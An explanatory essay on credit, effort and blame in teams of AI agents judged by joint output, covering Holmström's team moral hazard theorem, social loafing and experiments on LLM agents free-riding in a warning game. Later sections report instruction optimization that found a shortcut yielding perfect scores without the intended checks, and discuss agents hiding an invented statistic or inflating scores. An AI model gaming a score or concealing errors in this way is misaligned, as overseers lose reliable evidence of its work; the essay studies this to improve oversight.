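# Individual responsibility in teams of AI agents judged by their joint output

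## The problem of judging one agent by a team's output

Developers of AI systems often split a task among several AI agents, which together produce one joint output, such as a report, a program or a mathematical proof. The overseer, meaning whoever judges, audits or trains the team, can usually grade this output easily, but it is much harder to work out from the grade how any one agent performed. This problem is older than AI. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, compare it to a university group project, where the students share one grade and the professor cannot watch each of them work.

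Suppose a team has a researcher that searches the web and writes notes, a writer that turns the notes into a report, and a checker that compares the report with its sources before it goes out. The overseer sees only the report and gives it 90 out of 100. All three agents may have done their jobs. Or the researcher may have stopped after one search, and the writer noticed how thin the notes were and redid the research. The checker may have approved the report without reading it, which did no harm because the report happened to have no serious mistakes. Or the checker may have deleted a correct paragraph from a report that would have scored 95 without a checker.

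Suppose, generously, that the score is a plain sum of what the researcher, the writer and the checker put in:

r + w + c = 90

That is one equation with three unknowns, and (40, 40, 10), (10, 80, 0) and (50, 45, −5) all satisfy it. Marking nine more reports from the same team barely helps if the members behave the same way each time, because the overseer gets the same equation ten times. Contributions in real teams also don't simply add up. Good notes are worth nothing if the writer ignores them, and a checker's value depends on how many mistakes the others leave behind. *CANTANTE* (2026), a method for improving teams of agents, warns in its instructions to the AI judge that "identical predictions or system scores do not imply identical contributions".

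### Agents, teams and their size

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites an international standard that defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. This definition is broad enough to include some thermostats. Developers use a narrower working definition. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. An LLM, or large language model, is a program that produces text. In the loop, the model reads its situation, calls a tool such as a web search, reads the result and chooses the next call, until it stops. A multi-agent system is several agents working together. Anthropic's own research tool is much like the three-agent team. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude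 Research agent using multiple AI agents*, a lead agent plans the work, sub-agents search in parallel, and another agent handles the citations.

A team can have thousands of agents. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, which concerns whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. They found it about 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their joint output was a written proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

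The overseer here had nearly the best possible evidence that the result was right, but almost none about who had found it. Reading every message, at ten seconds each, would take a person 7,500 hours. It is also unclear who counts as part of the team. OpenAI's staff gave the agents an earlier result on a related problem, which nearly 100 other agents had produced. The staff also used a coding tool to collect the best ideas from separate groups and share them, and a different model wrote the Lean version. The first accounts credited the proof differently. OpenAI attributed it to an "internal OpenAI system", while the summary line of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credited "mathematicians at OpenAI".

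### Contribution, effort and blame

An overseer who asks how the checker "did" could be asking how much it contributed, whether it held back effort, or whether a failure was its fault. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

Contribution is how much of the joint output is due to one member, under a stated rule of comparison. The result depends heavily on that rule. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, measured the importance of agents by removing them, by running them on a different model, and by giving them better prompts. In a Minecraft planning task with a coordinating agent in charge of the others, they scored how evenly importance was spread across the team, with 1 meaning perfectly even. The score was 0.58 when they removed agents, which means importance was concentrated in a few of them, and 0.93 when they swapped the model. An overseer who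 wants to know how much the checker contributed therefore has to specify whether the comparison is with no checker, a checker on another model, or a checker with better instructions. The answer also depends on what the overseer is scoring. In a medical team, Lu and colleagues found agents that improved the diagnoses while making the team's ethics score worse.

Effort is work that burdens a member and that the member can withhold. For an AI agent, the burden may be tokens, time, extra checks or a reward given up. Free-riding is withholding effort because others will bear the loss or make up for it. A good result is weak evidence of effort, as an experiment in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) illustrates. In its text game, an agent can pay to uncover a hidden hazard in another agent's case and then post a warning. Malenfant had an automatic procedure rewrite the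 instructions of one model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise the game score. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of paid look-ups fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The most attractive option in that version of the game was always the dangerous one, and the new instructions exploited this pattern. When Malenfant kept the instructions and changed the pattern, success fell to 12.5% and then to zero.

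Whether that was free-riding is debatable, since nobody needed the look-ups as long as the pattern held. Low effort can be laziness or efficiency. It is just as common for hard work to contribute nothing, as when a researcher spends hours on a database with nothing useful in it. Judging an agent's effort also partly means judging what it *could* have done. A checker that missed an error because it never looked may send exactly the same message as one that looked but was not capable of seeing it.

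Blame concerns a run that failed. Naming the agent and the step responsible is failure attribution, and researchers do not agree on what "responsible" means. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, pick the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, take account of roles: if a later member has the job of catching the mistake and could still repair it, the blame moves to that member when it lets the mistake through. Now let the researcher invent a statistic, the writer copy it and the checker approve it. On the first definition the researcher is to blame, on the second the checker. I don't

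 know is a common answer too: the experts who labelled failed runs for Zhang and colleagues were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, often because several agents had made mistakes in the same run.

Which definition is better depends on what the overseer wants to fix. Fixing the researcher removes this error at its source, while fixing the checker also guards against other members' future errors. An agent's share of the blame also does not necessarily match its share of the contribution. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) found agents that supplied little of the final answer's content but could still greatly lower the score when disrupted.

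### Measuring, deterring, auditing, training

Estimating each member's contribution is a separate problem from deterring free-riding. An accurate estimate deters nobody if nothing depends on it. A teacher may get every student to work, without measuring who did what, by announcing that one student chosen at random will have to defend the whole project. An AI agent that runs once and then shuts down, however, cannot learn from a bad grade. The grade can change behavior only if the agent is told in its prompt that it will be graded, or if training on the grade changes the model that later agents run on.

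How much error is tolerable also depends on the overseer's purpose. When an auditor examines a single finished run, blaming the wrong agent leads to the wrong repair. Training uses many runs, so random errors in the credit tend to average out, but a consistent bias remains. For example, if longer messages always earn more credit, the agents will learn to write longer messages. Having many runs also allows comparisons that the auditor of a single run cannot make. In *CANTANTE*, the team answers the same query several times with differently configured agents, and the AI judge compares the runs before giving each agent a credit between −1 and +1 for each run.

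### What the overseer can see

All of these judgments depend on the overseer's level of view. Four levels cover most cases.

| Level of view | What the overseer has | Example from the three-agent team |
|---|---|---|
| Joint output only | The result and its score | The report and its 90 |
| Each agent's messages | Everything the agents wrote | The researcher's notes, the writer's drafts, the checker's "approved" |
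| Full trace | Also every agent's inputs, tool calls and settings | The checker's prompt, and a tool log with no source opened before it approved |
| A trace that can be replayed | Also a working copy of the system | The same run, restarted at the checker's turn with a different checker |

Even authorship is hard to recover from the joint output alone. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, asked two language models which agent had written each stretch of a text. With four agents, the models attributed 28% to 32% of the tokens correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among equal shares. A statistical method that compared the text with a prototype for each agent attributed 73% to 77% correctly. The best results, 82% to 87%, came from hidden statistical marks in each agent's choice of words, which have to be set up before the run starts.

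The test was also easier than the three-agent case because the language models read the agents' own messages joined together. In the three-agent example, the writer writes every word of the report, so a model that correctly identified the author of every passage would name only the writer and miss the researcher and the checker.

In papers on AI agents, "output-only" usually means the outputs of *every* agent, which is the second level in the table and includes much more than the joint output. Chen and colleagues use it this way, for logs that hold what each agent wrote but leave out the prompts and context it received. Papers also describe the same kind of record differently. Zhang and colleagues describe their records of failed runs as full conversation logs, Nian and colleagues class methods that work on such records as needing complete trajectories, and Chen and colleagues call the same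 records partially observable. By Chen and colleagues' count, the missing inputs make a reliable verdict impossible in at least 21% of those 184 failures. Their own traces hold each agent's complete input and output at every step, the available tool logs, the prompts and the system's design.

Even with a full trace, an overseer has to guess what would have happened if an agent had been absent or acted differently. Lu and colleagues tested such guesses by having an AI judge predict how runs of the Minecraft task would end without certain agents, then running the team without them. The judge was wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success where the team failed. Replay replaces the guess with an experiment by restarting a run from a recorded point with one thing changed. However, each replay requires new model calls, and a single replay is weak evidence because, as Jiang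 and colleagues point out, a rerun can change everything downstream of the intervention and adds random variation of its own.

Even when most of a team's activity is recorded, a large volume of records makes it harder to see what each agent did. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack involving many AI agents, it had over a thousand extremely long transcripts, lacked records of a small part of the activity, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents it described as "often-unreliable".

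### What counts as one agent

It is harder to tell what counts as one member in a team of AI agents than in a team of students. "The checker" could mean the model, which is a set of trained weights, or one running copy of that model, with its own record of the conversation so far. It could also mean the role, which consists of a prompt, a set of tools and a place in the workflow, and which any number of copies can fill in turn.

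These units overlap. The researcher, the writer and the checker may all run on the same weights, in which case blaming "the model" for the checker's lapse also blames the other two. In the main experiments of Lu and colleagues, every agent ran on GPT-5.4, so the differences in importance between agents came from their roles, prompts and positions. The Navier–Stokes agents also shared one model, but OpenAI moved them to a further-trained version partway through, so an agent's weights changed even if its task stayed the same.

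Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself and ask whether that makes one agent or eighteen. For legal purposes, they would group entities that pursue the same goals. An overseer can often take a more practical approach and pick the unit it can change. If the remedy is a new prompt, the unit is the role. If one copy has filled its context with false information, discarding that copy may be enough. If the remedy is retraining, the unit is the model, and retraining the checker also changes every other role that runs on the same weights. For the audit of a single run, the natural unit is the running copy in its role, because it received the inputs and sent the messages in the trace.

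Legal liability for harm done by a team of agents is a separate question, which concerns the people and companies that build and deploy the agents. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

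## Why members hold back when only the team's output is rewarded

An overseer who cannot tell who did what can still reward the team for its result and hope that this makes everyone work. The economist Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that this cannot fully succeed if the rewards have to come out of what the team produces, because at least one member will do better by slacking however the team divides it.

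Border (2004) sets out the theorem's assumptions in *Moral hazard in teams*, a short commentary. The team has at least two members. Each chooses their own level of effort, which the others cannot observe, and bears its cost. Output rises with each member's effort and does not depend on chance. A sharing rule sets each member's pay according to total output, and the payments always add up to that output, which economists call budget balance. The best efforts are those that maximise the surplus, which is output minus everyone's effort costs. According to the theorem, no such sharing rule makes these efforts an equilibrium, in which no member can gain by changing only their own effort.

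The short proof compares slopes. To maximise the surplus, a member should keep adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds to output. A member who looks only at their own pay will go that far only if the pay rises one for one with output. In a team of three, then, everyone's pay needs a slope of 1:

s₁′ = s₂′ = s₃′ = 1

Here s₁′ is the extra pay that member 1 gets when output rises by one unit. But the payments add up to the output, so one more unit of output means exactly one more unit of pay for the whole team:

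s₁′ + s₂′ + s₃′ = 1

Both lines can be true only in a team of one.

### Three members and one output

Suppose a team of three produces e₁ + e₂ + e₃, where eᵢ is member i's effort, and effort e costs a member e²/2. Each extra unit of effort adds one unit of output at a marginal cost of e, so output minus the cost of effort is highest when every member works at e = 1. The team then produces 3 at a total effort cost of 1.5, which leaves a surplus of 1.5.

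Under equal shares, a member gets only a third of whatever an extra unit of effort produces, and so stops at e = 1/3. The team produces 1, the effort costs about 0.17, and the surplus is 0.83. Members would find it hard to keep a promise to work harder. If all three put in 1, each ends up with 0.5 after the cost of effort. If one member cuts back to 1/3 while the other two stay at 1, that member ends up with 0.72 and the others with 0.28 each.

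Unequal shares do worse than equal ones in this example. If one member owns the whole output, that member puts in an effort of 1, the others put in nothing, and the surplus is 0.5. A bigger team does not help much. With n members on equal shares, each puts in 1/n, so the team produces 1 whatever its size, while the best possible surplus, n/2, grows with the team.

The slope argument covers only smooth sharing rules, which is why Border labels it a fake proof. A rule could instead have a sudden drop, such as a heavy fine for missing a target, and the full proof covers these rules too. Suppose output comes in at 2.9 instead of 3. Any one of the three members might have cut their effort from 1 to 0.9, which saves them 0.095. Since the overseer doesn't know who did it, a rule that deters all three has to take at least 0.095 from each, or 0.285 in total. But output fell by only 0.1, and the rule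 must still divide the remaining 2.9 among the members, because there is nobody outside the team to receive the fines.

### An outsider who breaks the budget

Holmström's answer was to bring in an outsider who takes the output and pays each member the full value of that output, minus a fee of 2. Each member's pay is now e₁ + e₂ + e₃ − 2, which rises one for one with output, so each works up to e = 1. The team produces 3, each member receives 1, and the outsider breaks even. A slightly higher fee would leave the outsider a profit.

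The overseer needs to see only the joint output for this to work. That output reveals nothing about any individual, but everyone works, so there is no shirker to identify. Holmström took the result as a reason why firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers should have an advantage over partnerships, which have to divide all their output among the partners.

However, the payments balance only at an output of 3. At 2.5, the members receive 1.5 between them and the outsider keeps 1, so each unit of lost output leaves the outsider 2 better off. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, pointed out that this tempts the outsider to undermine the team. The outsider could secretly offer one member a little over 0.5 to do nothing. Output would fall to 2, the members' official payments would fall to zero, and the outsider would keep almost 1.5 after the bribe.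 Eswaran and Kotwal offer this as an explanation of why firms rely more on supervision than on budget breaking, even though supervisors cost money and a fee does not.

The members also need money of their own. If output falls below 2, the formula makes them pay the outsider, and if nobody works, each owes 2. This is a strange thing to demand of employees, and most could not afford it in a team that produced anything valuable.

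### Targets and group penalties

Setting an output target avoids negative pay. Border describes a scheme that pays each member a fixed sum if the team's output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. If the target is 3 and the payment is 0.9, a member who works nets 0.4. A member who cuts back even slightly loses the 0.9 and can net at most zero.

The scheme has a second equilibrium in which nobody works. If the other two members do nothing, the third would have to put in 3, at a cost of 4.5, to earn 0.9. So the result depends on what members expect one another to do. The scheme also requires the team to give up an output of 2.99, which no member will want to do. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, observes that once a low output appears, all the members would like to cancel the contract and share the output. To bind themselves, they have to promise the output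 to an outsider, who then has a reason to want the team to fail.

Rasmusen found a group penalty that needs no outsider to collect it, because one member receives what the others lose. If output falls short, a lottery picks one member, who takes the entire output plus a fine from each of the others. Rasmusen calls this a "massacre" contract and compares it with a "scapegoat" contract, in which the lottery picks one member to pay the fine and the rest share the proceeds.

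Suppose the fine is 5 and one member of the team of three does nothing, so output is 2. Under the scapegoat contract, each member has a one in three chance of losing 5 and a two in three chance of gaining 3.5. Under the massacre contract, each has a two in three chance of losing 5 and a one in three chance of gaining 12. Both gambles are worth 2/3 on average, the same as an equal share of the output, so they add no deterrent for a member who cares only about average pay. Risk-averse members, who would give up some average pay to avoid a gamble, dislike both contracts, and they dislike the massacre more because its payoffs vary more. Rasmusen proved that in a team of identical members, if any budget-balancing contract can bring about the best efforts, the massacre contract can.

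The lottery works only if the members are risk-averse enough or have enough to lose. The contract also has to run it immediately, because everybody would rather cancel it before the draw, while the winner will block any change afterwards. Rasmusen concedes that random punishment may be morally distressing, but notes that nobody suffers it as long as everyone works. That assumes luck plays no part in the team's output. Whenever output fell short by accident, the lottery would ruin people even though everyone had done their job.

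### When the output gives more away

So far the output has been a single number. An overseer might instead score a report separately for coverage and accuracy. Battaglini (2006), in *Joint production in teams*, worked out how much this helps. A rule that balances the budget and limits how much any member can lose can bring about the best efforts, in all but coincidental cases, exactly when

(total dimensions of the members' actions) / (n − 1) < dimensions of the output

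Three members who each choose only how hard to work have three action dimensions between them. Dividing by one less than the number of members gives 3/2 = 1.5, which is less than 2, so two scores are enough. One score is not enough for a team of any size n, because n/(n − 1) is always more than 1. This is Holmström's impossibility result.

Counting dimensions shows why the condition takes this form. On a plot of coverage against accuracy, the target is the point the report reaches when everybody works. If the researcher, the writer or the checker slacks by varying amounts, the scores move away from that point along a curve specific to that member. Two curves in a plane may cross again elsewhere, but three will not normally all pass through the same point again. So if the report misses the target because one member slacked, at least one other member could not have caused that miss alone. The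 overseer can fine the others and give the money to that member without knowing who slacked, and the payments still add up to the same total.

This is a lot to learn from the joint output alone, but the requirements grow quickly. A team of two needs three scores. If each of three members divides their effort among three concerns, the left side becomes 9/2, and the overseer needs five scores. Lapses by different members must also affect the scores differently, and the overseer must know in advance how each kind of lapse would change them. If the scores are noisy, or two members slack at once, the overseer may no longer be able to identify the innocent member.

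Other solutions require the overseer to see more than the joint output. *Implementation in teams* (2003) shows that seeing more than one intermediate result, such as a set of notes and a draft, may give the overseer enough information for an efficient sharing rule. In *How to share it out* (2017), even a noisy ranking of the members' efforts restores efficient effort. The overseer needs to know only roughly who worked harder, but an overseer who sees only the joint output doesn't have that information.

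The incentive to hold back also depends on how the members' efforts combine. In the example, the efforts add up, so two hard workers can partly cover for a slacker. Suppose instead that output is three times the *lowest* of the three efforts. A member who cuts back by 0.1 then lowers output by 0.3 and loses 0.1 under equal shares. Everybody faces a slope of 1 without an outsider, and all three can settle at e = 1. The theorem does not apply because it assumes that more effort from any member always raises output. Legros and Matthews (1993), in *Efficient and Nearly Efficient Partnerships*, proved that partnerships of this kind can be fully efficient. For many others, they showed that a team can get close to full efficiency if one partner takes an inefficient action with a small probability. How close depends on how large a loss the partners can bear.

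When output depends on the lowest effort, every common effort between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, so a team can settle at a low level. Nobody gains by working harder than the least diligent member. Chance failures add another problem. *The O-ring theory of the firm* (Rauh, 2018), named after the part that failed in the space shuttle Challenger, analyses production in which one failure anywhere ruins the product. If a member shirks, the product is certain to fail, and the overseer can respond by withholding everybody's bonus. But honest workers also lose their bonus whenever a colleague fails by chance, so the bonus has to grow with the team. In a simplified version, each member who works succeeds 95% of the time and needs average pay of at least 1 to make the effort worthwhile. The bonus must then be at least 1.17 in a team of three, 1.67 in a team of ten and 169 in a team of a hundred.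 Members of a larger team receive the bonus less often, so their average pay need not rise if they are risk-neutral. Rauh's workers dislike risk, so their average pay must rise too.

### Team pay in the laboratory and in a factory

Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, tested several of these schemes on 408 students at New York University. In most of the experiments, the students worked in anonymous groups of six. In each round, every student typed a number from 0 to 100 representing effort, and higher numbers cost the student more. The group's output was the sum of the six numbers plus or minus a random amount of up to 40, and each unit sold for 1.5 points. Students saw the group's output but not each other's numbers. The group's total earnings after costs were highest, on average, when every student chose 75. Under equal sharing, however, a student received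 only 0.25 of the 1.5 points that each unit of effort earned the group, so choosing 12.5 maximized the student's own expected earnings whatever the others did.

When equal sharing came first, average effort began at 34.86 and fell to 18.63 by round 25. The students never became quite as selfish as the theory predicts, but they ended at a quarter of the best effort. Groups that had worked well under another scheme did not keep those habits after switching to equal sharing. Equal sharing had a stronger effect on the scheme that followed it. Groups that had spent 25 rounds on equal sharing mostly put in less effort under the next scheme than groups that started with that scheme.

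The target scheme did badly. An effort of 75 was an equilibrium in theory, but groups that missed the target often enough gave up, and their output fell sharply. Much the same happened when Nalbantian and Schotter lowered the target, and again when they removed the random element. Groups that gave up were moving toward the scheme's second equilibrium. A member who works hard for an all-or-nothing payment is relying on five strangers, and a few misses are enough to make the effort seem not worth the risk. Individual checks produced full effort only when they were frequent.

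Among the group schemes, competition gave the highest average output, ahead of every target-based scheme. Nalbantian and Schotter set two groups of six against each other, and the losing group paid a transfer to the winners. Each group's result could be judged against the other's, which was not possible in the single-group schemes.

That result calls for caution because all a student could do was type a number. *Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2017) examines what happens when the person designing the rewards does not know everything the members can do. In one example, two workers compete for a bonus, and each has an extra option that takes no effort, such as stealing credit for the other's work. A worker who steals wins if the other works normally, but the only equilibrium is for both to steal, and then the team produces nothing. Dai and Toikka prove that rewards which rise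 and fall together for all members give a better worst-case guarantee than rewards which set members against one another, and that fixed shares of the output give the best guarantee of all. The guarantee can still be worthless if the team is not profitable enough. Fixed shares look poor under Holmström's theorem, but that theorem assumes a designer who knows the whole game.

Evidence from workplaces is more favorable to team pay. *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity* (Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan, 2003) studied a garment plant that moved over three years from paying workers for their own output to paying groups for theirs. Productivity rose by 14% on average, although on the slope argument alone it should have fallen. The gain was largest for the earliest teams and shrank as more workers joined. The plant adopted teamwork at the same time, so the study could not isolate the effect of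 the pay change. Some workers may have free-ridden, but the gains from working together may have outweighed the loss. Still, the combined effect is what matters to a manager choosing between the two systems.

Most of the earlier field studies that Nalbantian and Schotter reviewed also found that group pay raised productivity, but many of the studies did not rule out other explanations.

### Why people free-ride less than they could

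Part of the answer is that the theorem rules out only the best efforts, so members can still make good ones. In the example of three members, equal shares still deliver more than half of the possible surplus. The problem is also close to its worst when efforts simply add up. A garment that needs every seam is closer to the case in which the lowest effort determines the output.

People who work side by side can usually see who is slacking, even if their manager cannot, and they expect to keep working together. Garicano, Meirowitz and Rayo (2017), in *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams*, model a team whose members observe one another's efforts and pay one another voluntary bonuses. A member who refuses to pay puts the whole relationship at risk, so if the relationship is valuable enough, the team can reach the most efficient levels of effort without an outside budget breaker. When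 members have private information about how hard effort is for them, however, anyone can excuse low effort by claiming that it was unusually hard that day, and only a budget breaker can restore full efficiency.

Some people also dislike letting others down. *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers* found, in an experiment with real tasks, that equal sharing raised the output of less able workers, possibly because they wanted to avoid feeling guilty towards their partners. Given a choice, participants still preferred payment for their own output to equal sharing, and preferred either to winner-takes-all. Nalbantian and Schotter's students had much less reason to feel guilty, since they never learned who was in their group and could not talk to the other members. That may be why the laboratory results were so much worse than the factory's.

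### Rewards for teams of AI agents

The theorem's key assumption usually fails in training, because a reward is just a number and a program can give the same number to every agent. If a report scores 90, the researcher, the writer and the checker can each receive 90. Each agent's reward then rises one for one with the score, as under the outsider's scheme, but there is no fee to collect. The developer also gains nothing from a bad report, so Eswaran and Kotwal's objection doesn't apply.

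A developer can restore budget balance by accident, though, by charging each agent for the tokens it uses and giving it a third of the team's score. This recreates the partnership, and in the worked example an agent again maximises its own reward at an effort of 1/3. Running all three roles on the same weights does not necessarily help. Effort will still drift towards 1/3 if the training program reinforces each copy's messages according to that copy's third of the score minus its own charge, but towards 1 if it reinforces every message according to the full score minus all the charges.

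Making each agent's reward rise by the right amount as the team's output improves removes one reason to hold back. But an agent can also hold back because a shared reward contains so little information about what that agent did. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI agents respond to such payoffs at all when they are prompted rather than trained.

The budget constraint fully applies when agents share something scarce. For example, three companies might each supply one agent for a job and split the client's fee equally. A company that spends more on computing power for its agent pays the whole cost but receives only a third of the benefit. The company, rather than its agent, therefore has a reason to free-ride, which it can do by choosing a cheaper model. A platform that runs the marketplace could act as the outsider and keep the fee when a job falls short. But it would then profit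 from failed jobs, and it could cause them more discreetly than by bribery, for instance by giving one agent a slow search tool.

The problem is worse when the pot is fixed. If a team has a million tokens to divide for its next task however well it did on this one, the slopes add up to zero instead of one. A rule based only on the joint output then cannot reward every member for raising it, because any gain for one member comes out of the others' shares. The developer can get around this by withholding some of the pot after a poor result, which amounts to breaking the budget.

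Collective punishment is harder to apply to AI agents. In training, every agent would get a reward of zero whenever the team missed a target. That works only if some attempts succeed, because when every attempt scores zero, training has no better attempt to reinforce. The team can then stay stuck, much as the students did after missing their target, though for a different reason. Since the developer can give every agent the full score rather than a share of it, such an all-or-nothing reward is seldom needed. Rasmusen's lottery is even less useful. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so agents are risk-neutral by design, and the lottery gives them exactly the same average reward as an equal share would.

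For deployed agents, the obvious collective punishment is to shut down the whole team and start a new one. This may repair the team, but it is a doubtful deterrent, because a copy that was about to finish anyway loses nothing unless its training or prompt makes it treat a shutdown as something to avoid. If the threat did work, it would also discourage agents from reporting each other's misconduct. The members in Holmström's model could not hide a low output, but a team of AI agents can hide the fact that a statistic in its report is invented. If all of them will be shut down when the overseer finds out, the innocent agents have as much reason to keep quiet as the guilty one.

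Full shared rewards have the same flaw in a milder form. Developers rarely know everything their agents can do, so Dai and Toikka's warning against setting team members against one another is quite relevant to them. But in Dai and Toikka's model, the designer sees the output's true value. When agents can inflate the score instead of improving the report, a reward that rises for everyone at once gives each agent a reason to go along with the inflation.

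## Whether AI agents hold back effort in teams

Agents with an incentive to hold back effort may not do so. People often work harder than the theory predicts, and AI agents may not respond to the incentive at all. Free-riding is also hard to recognise, because other problems lead to the same bad result. Suppose the three-agent team sends out a report containing an invented statistic. The checker may have skipped the check to save tokens (free-riding). It may have opened the source but lacked the skill to see that the number was missing (inability). It may have checked an early draft while the writer was adding the number to a later one (failed coordination). Or it may have found the problem but approved the report because the researcher and the writer both vouched for the number (conformity).

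An overseer who sees only the report cannot tell which of these happened, yet each needs a different remedy. A larger reward may stop free-riding, but it will not teach a weak model to read sources. To find the cause, the overseer has to change one thing at a time and see whether the behavior changes. A free-rider should work harder when it gets more of the benefit. An agent that lacks the skill will also fail when it works alone. A coordination failure goes away when a single agent does the whole job, and conformity goes away when nobody tells the agent what its colleagues think.

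### Social loafing in people

Psychologists also had to separate low effort from poor coordination in human groups. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, asked students to clap and shout as loudly as they could, alone and in groups. Each student made less noise in a group, but that could have been poor timing rather than low effort. In a second experiment, the students wore blindfolds and headphones, and the experimenters sometimes told them they were shouting with others when they were shouting alone. Students reached 82% of their solo level when they believed one other person was shouting with them, and 74% when they believed five others were. They had nobody to coordinate with, so the drop came from effort. Latané and colleagues called this drop in effort social loafing. Real groups lost even more, and the extra loss came from poor coordination.

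In *Social Loafing*, Karau and Williams (1993) combined 78 studies and found that people worked less hard in groups than alone, with a moderate average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. People loafed less when someone could evaluate their individual work, when the task mattered to them, and when they expected their co-workers to do badly.

### Paying to warn someone else

The text game that Malenfant calls the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game tests AI agents on effort that mainly benefits somebody else. In the main version, two agents each own a case with several options. Every option has a visible value, and one option in each case is secretly unsafe. In the query stage, an agent can answer an easy question about its own case, which earns it 0.35, or pay 0.10 to learn which option is unsafe in its partner's case. In the warning stage, an agent that paid can post an anonymous note about what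 it learned. In the decision stage, each agent picks an option in its own case. Picking the most valuable safe option earns 0.15, and if both agents do so, each earns another 0.50.

If both agents query and heed the warnings, each ends up with 0.55. If neither queries, each gets 0.35. If only one does, it ends up with −0.10 while its partner gets 0.50. Querying is therefore worthwhile only for an agent that is at least 90% sure its partner will query too.

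Malenfant had eighteen models play the game. GPT-5.6 Sol queried every time, and its teams always succeeded. Several other models had a team score of zero, for very different reasons. Gemma-2-2B queried in 78% of cases, but its queries rarely led to a correct warning that the partner then acted on. Mistral NeMo 12B mostly failed to write its moves in the required format. Fable 5 usually took the reward for its own question. Of these three, only Fable 5's record looks much like free-riding.

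A separate test isolated the incentive. A program played the partner, and it always queried, warned accurately and followed any warning it received. The agent's own choice therefore decided whether the team succeeded. The prompt told the agent to pursue its own payoff and stated its share of the team reward, which came to 1 in total. If k is the cost of a query, querying pays when

share − k > 0.35, or share > 0.35 + k

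At the usual cost of 0.10, an agent needs more than 45% of the team reward for the query to be worthwhile to it. At a cost of 0.20, it needs more than 55%. Two agents cannot both have that share, which is the problem Holmström's theorem describes. Even when an agent's share is below the threshold, the query benefits the team, because it secures a reward of 1 for a sacrifice that never exceeded 0.75 in the test.

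Malenfant collected 3,015 decisions from each of five models, at nine costs and many shares. A model's actual threshold at each cost is the share at which it queried half the time.

| Model | Average distance from the predicted threshold | Queries when querying meant a private loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | No threshold, always above half | 70.2% |
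| Fable 5 | No threshold, always above half | 97.9% |

Misunderstanding the payoffs does not explain the differences between the models. When Malenfant asked which action paid more, four of the models were always right and Nemotron was right 99.7% of the time. Fable 5 typically acknowledged the loss and queried anyway, once explaining that it would "not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain".

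Opus's small error in the table is a little misleading. Just below the threshold, where helping meant a loss of 0.05, Opus helped in 15% of cases. Across all cases where helping meant a loss, it helped in 46%, so it was often more likely to help when the loss was larger. Malenfant links this to explanations in which Opus put its partner's safety first.

Fable 5's willingness to help at a loss did not carry over to the full game, where it queried in 27% of cases at a cost of 0.10 and in 6% at a cost of 0.15. This may be because the program guaranteed a cooperative partner, while in the full game a query earns no team reward unless the partner queries too.

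Malenfant also enlarged the team, which allows a rough comparison with Latané's shouting students. Sol still queried in 96% of cases in a team of ten, and Nemotron's rate stayed between 36% and 50% at every team size. Opus fell from 90% in a team of two to 15% in a team of ten, with every move in the correct format. The team reward depended on all ten agents choosing correctly, so by Malenfant's formula a query is worthwhile only if each of the nine colleagues is about 99% likely to query. Opus may therefore have stopped because it thought the others were not likely enough to query, rather than because it left the work to them, as in social loafing.

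Putting names on the warnings had little consistent effect. Across thirteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, the average query rate changed by 0.2 percentage points. People loaf less when someone can evaluate their individual work, but the names had no consequences for the agents. Ten of the thirteen models never achieved team success, with or without names.

### Reaching the score without the effort

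An agent may also stop making an effort because it has found a shortcut. Muse's instructions were rewritten using GEPA, an existing method in which a model reviews its own past attempts and their scores and proposes better instructions. With the new instructions, Muse's teams always succeeded and almost never queried. Malenfant ran GEPA three times, and each run arrived at the same rule, which was to assume that the most valuable option is unsafe and take the next one. Nobody had told the model about this pattern. When Malenfant changed the pattern, the new instructions failed. Muse still succeeded in 89% to 100% of games with its original instructions, so the changed game was not too hard.

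Opus also reached 100% in all three runs. With one set of instructions it queried every time, and with the other two it almost never did. When the pattern changed, Opus still scored 100% with the first set, but its scores with the other two collapsed, as Muse's had. An overseer who saw only the scores before the change would have had no reason to prefer one set over another.

Malenfant's remedy is CREDIT, short for Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer. For each pair of cases, it creates four versions that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearances can solve them all. It then replays each version with and without the agent's query:

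value of a query = team's score with the query − best score without it

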